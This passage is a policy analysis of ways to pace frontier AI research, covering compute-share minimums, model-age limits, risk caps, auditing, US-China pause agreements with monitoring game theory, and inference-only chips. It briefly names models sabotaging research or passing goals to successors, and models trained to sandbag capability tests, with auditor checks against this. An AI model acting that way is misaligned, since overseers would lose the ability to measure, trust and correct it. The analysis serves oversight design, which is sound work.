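The safety minimum is the hard part to enforce, because most research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator knows less about the research than the company does. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies publish the results and code from research done with this compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A company that used the compute for capability research would supply all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of research it had to publish, which would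 make the safety findings less useful. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capability research, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

Under the earlier arrival formula, a constant 5% research share delays the end of the takeoff period by about 15 months, but nearly all the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. The government could shift some of the delay later by measuring capability regularly and lowering the research share as models improved. Companies might respond by training models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on research tasks and checking whether hidden ability appeared.

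### Keeping the newest models out of research

The third option limits which models may do AI research. In the group's main example, a model could help only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model that wanted to sabotage research, or to give its successor its own goals, would get no chance to do so for nine months. Companies would also probably release new models to the public before using them for research, the reverse of the present order.

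Under Gan's progress equation, this rule slows a lab most late in takeoff. At the start of the takeoff period, using a nine-month-old model instead of the newest one slows research by only about 17%. If the rule first applied in month 15, when a full-speed lab is halfway through the capability index, research would be about 60% slower, because models would have improved so much by then. Applied from the start, the rule delays the end of takeoff by about seven and a half months, half the delay caused by the 5% research share. But it doubles the time the lab spends on the second half of the index, from three months to six, while the 5% share adds only about one month there.

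The rule also has little effect if automated research does not speed up progress much, so people who doubt the speedup lose little by accepting the rule.

To enforce a limit on research compute, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post adds that it is hard to say when training ends, since a company could keep updating an old model. The commenter also warns that capabilities might build up without the feedback on alignment that comes from real use.

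*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a shorter wait as one of five principles for a federal law. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, that a qualified agency could extend it, and that safety work would be exempt.

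Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants for alignment work.

### A cap on assessed risk

The fourth option is for the government to set a maximum on the chance that each company causes a catastrophe in a coming period. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that chance. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. The group calls the 1% limit "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

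The group considers a well-run cap the best of the four options because it rewards safety as well as slowness. A company could stay under the limit by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving, or by choosing a safer training method that was ten times less efficient. Several companies might even agree on such a method, because it would lower each company's assessed risk.

A cap also slows progress mainly near the end, when the danger is greatest. In Gan's scenario, the cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and a lab running at full speed does not reach it until month 13 of 18.

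The system depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for low estimates. It also needs numerical risk estimates, which even METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, has not included in its existing reviews. The blogger thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Anthropic, for example, wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

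### Acting only at a threshold, or taxing research

Under the IFP plan, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. It would intervene only after a company crossed a threshold, by giving the company incentives to move compute and staff from that research to customers, new applications or safety work. People who disagree about how much automation will speed up progress could still agree on this rule, because those who expect little acceleration would expect the rule never to apply.

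IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. IFP does not set the thresholds itself. If the government waits for a threshold to be crossed and progress accelerates as quickly as in Gan's scenario, where the second half of the index takes three months, officials would have little time to confirm that a company had crossed it and get the company to act.

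A tax on research compute would let each company choose its own research share but make research more expensive. The AI Futures Project includes taxes in its wider list of possible instruments, but not among its four options. A modest tax would probably change little. Anthropic earned almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute it spent on paying customers, yet it still used most of its compute for research. Even if additional customers brought in much less, a tax that doubled the price of research compute would add only one dollar, per dollar of compute, to what the company already gives up by not serving them. The government also could not know in advance how much a given tax rate would slow any company. A company could also avoid the tax by describing its research as customer service, which is a problem for nearly all of these rules.

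### Telling research from customer service

Inspectors can tell training from inference because the two use chips differently. But a model does inference both when it writes code for an experiment or reads the results and when it writes code for a customer. Inspectors can't distinguish the research from the customer work by examining the chips, because the difference lies in who asked for the work and where the output went.

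To check a customer minimum, auditors would therefore need the company's accounts, contracts and internal records as well as readings from its data centres. The AI Futures Project wants them to work inside the company like employees with special privileges. They would confirm that outside customers were independent of the company and that it was not getting training data back from them. AI models could do some of the auditing, since the auditors could erase each copy's memory afterwards to protect trade secrets.

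The group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check the shares if the penalties for cheating were harsh. That is plausible for a large violation, because moving a big fraction of a company's chips takes many people. It would be harder for staff to notice that someone had used a new model for a few days to fix a training program. Publication works only for the safety share, because the work done for customers is private.

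Inspectors could eventually rely more on technical checks. Network monitors inside a data centre could help confirm how a company divides its compute, and cryptographic proofs could confirm which programs ran without revealing their contents. IFP wants the government and industry to jointly test these tools and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

Auditors also need access that a company cannot withdraw. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it as soon as a finding might delay training. Another comment notes that bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks. Amodei wants a similar system for AI, and Diario TI reports that his proposed law would require every frontier company to admit outside evaluators. He thinks these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether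 a company follows the practices it claims, according to The Indian Express.

### Whether a risk cap and a limit on delay can both be kept

A government that fears a foreign rival will want to limit delay as well as danger. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a government can promise both. In the paper's scenario, the government caps the combined hazard of three companies at 4.9% a month and allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late. The takeoff period can therefore last at most 30 months.

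Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a lab put all its compute into that work, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the lab would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no rule could satisfy both the cap and the time limit.

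A real lab also has to develop its models. Gan describes a plan, based on the replay identity, in which the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late, using one eighth of its compute for development and the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether the lab can keep both.

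Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual scale removes 8.3% of all later danger. The two promises cannot both be kept if the true figure is below about 4.8%, and the plan keeps both if it is above about 5.8%. Nobody has measured this figure, and it could easily lie outside that range. The result also assumes that methods developed on weak models still protect strong ones. If half of that knowledge did not carry over, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

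At the 69% level, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If safety research is as productive as assumed, another version of the plan also leaves an 8% risk, but customers lose 4.1% of the value instead of 13%.

A minimum share or a model-age rule delays progress by the same amount however well safety research works, so a government can promise the delay but not the level of danger. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed the lab by a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models. A model-age rule with the same delay would raise it by 16.8 points. A risk cap holds the danger steady, but the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive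 as assumed.

### When a foreign rival keeps racing

The calculation above leaves out what a rival does. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind, learns from the leader and never slows down. The leading country's own risk falls from 75% to 65% under a risk cap, and to 68% under a rule that only older models may do research. But the risk of a catastrophe caused by either country rises.

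| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Global risk if the follower continues to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Risk cap | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models do research | 87% | 97% |
| Minimum shares, with 5% for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Year-long pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Year-long pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |

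The cap and the model-age rule do badly because they slow the leader late. The follower can then nearly catch up while both countries run very dangerous models. Gan also assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. Under the cap, the follower accounts for 47 points of the global risk instead of 13. The leader also loses most of its room to respond, since the follower is only six weeks from catching up at the closest point.

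This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing late, which is sound advice for a country with no close rival. If the leading country does have a close rival, minimum shares and an early pause for safety research look better, because the leader builds up safety knowledge early and still passes quickly through the most dangerous stage.

The increase in global risk depends on the assumption, in the table's middle column, that the first country to finish can end the danger from the second. If it can't, the second country goes through its own dangerous period anyway, so the cap makes almost no difference and the model-age rule lowers the risk slightly. Gan also keeps the cap fixed, whereas the AI Futures Project would loosen it if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. That flexibility would help only if American officials could see Chinese progress in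 time.

### Legal authority, the administration and Congress

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing today with little preparation, though it accepts that some of its measures may need approval from Congress. A long comment on the AI Futures Project's post argues that no existing law gives the government this power. Two statutes come closest:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it did not authorise tariffs in peacetime, which suggests that the court would also be sceptical of using it to divide up a company's compute.
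- The Defense Production Act lets the government direct the allocation of goods, but Congress wrote it to make factories produce more for national defence. Using it to make data centres do less research would be new.

The commenter also estimates that a new law and the detailed rules under it would take four to six years. Another commenter replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. A crisis could help a law pass faster, but an agency would usually still need a year or more to write the rules, unless Congress put the main numbers in the law itself. Members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for the start of the takeoff period, so a law on an ordinary timetable could easily come too late.

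In June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban one model, Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, welcomed the precedent but thought the ban was badly handled. The precedent is of limited use for throttling, because banning a model does not control how its developer divides compute between research and customers.

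The Trump administration has shown no support for limits on research compute. The president rejected new rules in September, and the White House accord sets no such limits.

Legislative proposals have moved closer to regulating research itself. Earlier in the year, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory tests and a government power to block the deployment of dangerous models. By November he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well. He prefers this to caps on compute, but has not said what level of capability should trigger a block.

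His November essay is an outline, not a bill. The three federal bills he supports in it, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, are meant to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information, but these do not limit research either. The AI Futures Project thinks a state might be able to enforce some of the Project's options. A federal law could prevent that by overriding state rules, which is one reason Amodei and thezvi want states to stay free to go further.

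### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Any of these laws would give officials power over a few very valuable companies. A minimum share limits that power because it applies equally to all frontier companies, and if an official took a bribe to ignore a violation, others could check the number. A risk cap is easier to abuse because an assessor could give a disfavoured company a high risk estimate, and the company would struggle to prove bias. In the discussion with Shapira, co-host Prakash Narayanan said that the ban on Claude Fable already looked selective and almost vengeful. Amodei's earlier proposal would limit the government's blocking power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and add safeguards against political favouritism.

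Setting no limits on the companies could also concentrate power. IFP warns that automated research could give one company much better models than outsiders can use, which could bring it great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations. A model-age rule reduces this danger if companies release new models during the waiting period.

Slower research also delays any benefits of later models, including new medicines and faster economic growth. IFP responds that frontier AI could still advance much faster than it does today, even with limits on its pace.

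Gan's measure of customer value gives a rough estimate of what customers would gain and lose. If a law raised customers' share of compute from 45% to 70% and cut capability research to 5%, customers would at first get services worth about 25% more. They would stay better off for about 11 months, until the missing improvements in quality outweighed the extra compute. By month 18, when a full-speed lab would have finished the takeoff period, their services would be worth less than half what that lab could offer.

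## Limits agreed between the United States and China

A national law can stop American labs from racing one another, but it leaves the United States in the same position as a lab that slows down alone. China can keep going, learn from what the Americans have already done, and overtake them if they wait too long. A government can force its own companies to slow down, but nobody can force the United States and China to, so each must see enough benefit in an agreement to join it and keep to it.

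An agreement helps mainly by letting both countries pause for longer. In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses alone and moves its research compute into safety can lower the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, but the follower catches up after 12 months. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27%. A joint pause of two years lowers it to 7%, and three years to 2.3%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

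### Why each country would cheat without monitoring

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models the agreement as a game between a leader and a follower, each of which can pause or advance. A country values survival at 1 and control of the most advanced AI at another 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that control. If one advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

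If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The table gives all four outcomes, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the United States and China also face a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Both therefore race and get 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused.

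### How much monitoring is enough

Monitoring helps because a country that discovers cheating early enough can restart its own research, and both countries then get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the honest country would get only 0.6 if it waited.

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheater, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which the honest country can still respond. The chance that a cheater escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

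e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

Cheating is deterred if the chance of not being caught in time is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. The monitoring rate m must then be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w, where w is the number of months the follower needs to catch up. At the start of the pause w is 12, so m must be at least 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the agreement.

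Monitoring at a monthly rate of m reduces the agreement's value to each country by 27 × m. Without that reduction, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so each will accept a monitoring rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. The required rate stays within this limit only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

This test checks only whether cheating is tempting, and a government may want more assurance. At the minimum monitoring rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The most monitoring either country would pay for at the start gives a 49% chance of catching a cheater in time. Raising that chance to 90% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

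### Why the agreement has a clock

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute to close the same gap, and the honest country has less time to respond. The table shows how this affects the agreement in Gan's example, a planned 36-month pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
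|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the monitoring. The capability gap between the leader and the follower is no smaller than when the pause began, so a government that watched only that gap would miss the change.

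If the countries also agree to match and verify each other's safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5. The extra safety work makes the joint pause less risky, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36 months remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

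Other changes shorten the agreement. The last workable date falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after discovering cheating, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

*AI breakout time* proposes a similar approach based on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which limited Iran's equipment so that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. The comparison suggests that limiting equipment as well as research could slow Gan's clock.

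### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and has no evidence for the value of controlling advanced AI. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the same formulas would require a response window of 8.9 months, and the agreement would last only until about month 11. The agreement would also end around month 11 if the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race, because the follower would have less to gain by cooperating.

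The agreement is also harder to sustain when the follower has as much compute as the leader. Such a follower, if six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not reach an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost but could at half that cost.

The game assumes a risk of 10% for a joint pause and 40% for a race, while Gan's takeoff scenario puts them at 2.3% and 80%. With the scenario's figures, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating. The agreement works only from month 6.1, after safety research has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk on the leader's own frontier is 25% instead of 75%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

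Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated undetected for all 36 months would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

The game also leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's 2020 argument that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. But repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since a country that cheated would lose the benefits of later agreements too. Even when an agreement passes every test, it remains a stable outcome for both countries to race, so they would still have to trust each other enough to start.

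The specific dates therefore deserve little confidence. The finding that the response window shrinks is more robust, because it holds in every version Gan tries that has a window.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a much longer pause, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the plan is a proposal and not a prediction.

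Five years is more than three times as long as Gan's agreement lasts. If Gan's equations ran for 60 months, then by the end a secret programme using all the follower's usual research compute could catch up in about one month. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going only until about month 37. For the agreement to last all five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of Gan's figure, and the leader would have to be able to restart almost immediately. These dates don't apply exactly to Plan A, because its pause begins at the end of the takeoff period and Gan's begins at the start.

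Plan A would also make it much harder to use all that compute in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would move nearly all their AI chips to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors could inspect. Other auditors would work in chip factories to make sure new chips went there too. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The United States could then account for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

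Suppose China hid the other 1.5% of its chips and used them all for research. If research normally takes half of its chips, the secret programme would have 3% of the usual research compute and, by Gan's equation, about 17% of the usual research speed. It would need about 30 months to catch up, compared with 12 in the original example. Even if China hid 10% of its chips, it would need about 21 months. If the hidden stock didn't grow, later programmes would have no more chips than earlier ones and the clock would almost stop, though better algorithms would still let the hidden chips do more each year.

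China would need stricter inspections of American compute than the United States would need of Chinese compute to get the same assurance. By the estimates given earlier, the United States has 10 to 16 times as much AI compute as China, so 1.5% of the American total equals 15% to 24% of China's.

Inspectors also can't stop a country from expelling them and openly using its whole stock of computers. The other side would know at once, but late in the pause it might have only a month to respond. Plan A addresses this by putting each side's newest computers on territory that the other can reach.

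Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* includes a guess that such rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. If so, the monitoring equipment would cost little compared with the chips, but the guess doesn't account for the military and commercial secrets each country might have to expose.

### A draft treaty, hidden chips and research by inference

MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the number of calculations anyone could use in a training run, track AI chips to enforce that limit, and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using existing AI applications.

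One of the treaty's fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary*, allows members to impose sanctions on countries that try to develop superintelligence and, if nothing else works, to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could enforce the agreement without every country joining. That may work against a small country with a few imported chips, but the threat of attack would be much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

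Inspectors could start checking declared data centres soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Later, devices built into the chips could report the chips' location remotely.

But these checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a country could develop better algorithms in one secret data centre and use them for training in another. American export controls have been slow to catch suspected smuggling. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business over an alleged scheme to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In an earlier case, prosecutors brought charges in August 2025 over exports that allegedly began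 in October 2022. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in both cases reconstructed the events from shipping and payment records months or years later. In Gan's example, almost three years would be far too long to discover a violation. A treaty with a full count of chips should do better, because current export controls govern sales and do not check where chips end up.

Research done by inference is harder to police than training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that once dangerous systems exist, limits on training matter less and governments must control how people run the models. Inspectors could use software to check every prompt, tool use and output for signs of restricted research. But inference needs relatively few chips, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that this monitoring would give high confidence only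 if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. A chip count that misses 1.5% of a country's chips may be good enough to prevent a huge training run but not research done by inference.

A related draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Article VII would also let an international agency limit how fast chips exchange data, because large training runs need fast connections. This limit would help distinguish training from inference, but it wouldn't show which inference was used for research.

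Inspectors may also struggle to prove that declared chips do only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three methods, any one of which would satisfy its author:

- The operator proves how the chips used more than 95% of their computation or memory.
- Inspectors have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, which would interrupt training.
- Inspectors recompute the model's outputs closely enough that less than 0.01% of the data leaving the chips could carry hidden information.

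The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. Plan A's estimate of one to two years therefore looks optimistic, though a large government programme could move faster than the few researchers now working on the problem.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

A "hardwired pause" would build the limit into the chips. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also restrict these chips to approved models. Co-authors William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years.

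The plan depends on the chip supply chain having few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on a single German company for their mirrors. A few governments could therefore stop the supply of new training chips. They would still have to register existing chips, check that nobody used them for training and gradually retire them. Fithian thinks owners would have trouble hiding many chips because such expensive equipment leaves manufacturing, sales and tax records.

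Cheating would also have to be on a very large scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write that training a significantly stronger model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheater would have to convince everyone else that it was using those chips for something legitimate.

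The three authors acknowledge that this protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a given model falls 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as Tadepalli's central estimate for general efficiency gains. A training run that would take a million chips today would take about 10,000 after five years and about 100 after ten. A pause on frontier training would probably slow these gains, but small experiments could continue on hardware that nobody could monitor.

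Inference-only chips prevent a model from training its successor, but they don't stop it from doing research. An approved model could still write code, analyse past experiments and propose better training methods for use on hidden chips or after the pause. The agreement would need separate rules on what people could ask models to do, and it would be difficult to tell research from customer service. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would allow some open research on training-capable chips at internationally governed sites.

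Some suitable hardware already exists. The start-up Taalas has built a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model fixed in its circuits, which produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. But that model has only 8 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies have had little reason to buy a chip that can run only one model when better models appear every few months, though a pause would remove much of that objection.

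*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that people could probably adapt some current inference chips for training without much effort. It rates chips designed to be bad at training as moderately feasible within one to four years. A pause that had to begin sooner would therefore depend on inspections at first.

### Where the two governments stand

By early December 2026, neither government had agreed to limit research compute, but the two had begun to discuss AI risks. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held their first AI dialogue around the time of President Xi's visit to Washington in September. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to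 add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a wider dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help build the technical contacts a later agreement would need. But each government would report its own incidents, so neither could use the channel to learn whether the other was running a secret research programme.

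When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military commitment would work in practice.

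Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his position in September. He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

American policy remained competitive in the meantime. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said after the summit that American labs had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chip controls can slow China's efforts to catch up, which gives the United States more time to respond to cheating. They may also make China less willing to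 join an agreement that would preserve its disadvantage.

### Doubts about political will

Some Chinese analysts already distrust American calls for restraint. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a Fudan University centre pointed to reports that Anthropic had filed to go public only days before its June call for a slowdown. Chinese officials could likewise suspect that a proposal from Washington would serve American companies.

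The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that any regulator could stop AI development when it is spread across so many companies and researchers. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its strongest models in June, the company said that people could already reproduce the vulnerability in question with rival systems. The article therefore recommends controlling the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development. Such controls might be easier to negotiate, but they would not slow research on stronger models. Some people also oppose a pause on principle. Semafor reports that those who favour faster AI development reject Plan A's premise that superintelligence is likely to destroy humanity.

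Supporters of restraint also have doubts. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more pessimistic about international limits, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause, but that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable.

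Holliday also suggests that the United States could pause alone for a time, which might encourage China to join. On Gan's baseline figures, China would have to join within about five months. The pause would use up the United States' 12-month window as China caught up, and after that point less than the required 6.9 months would remain. The two countries could then sustain an agreement only with cheaper monitoring or other changes to its terms.
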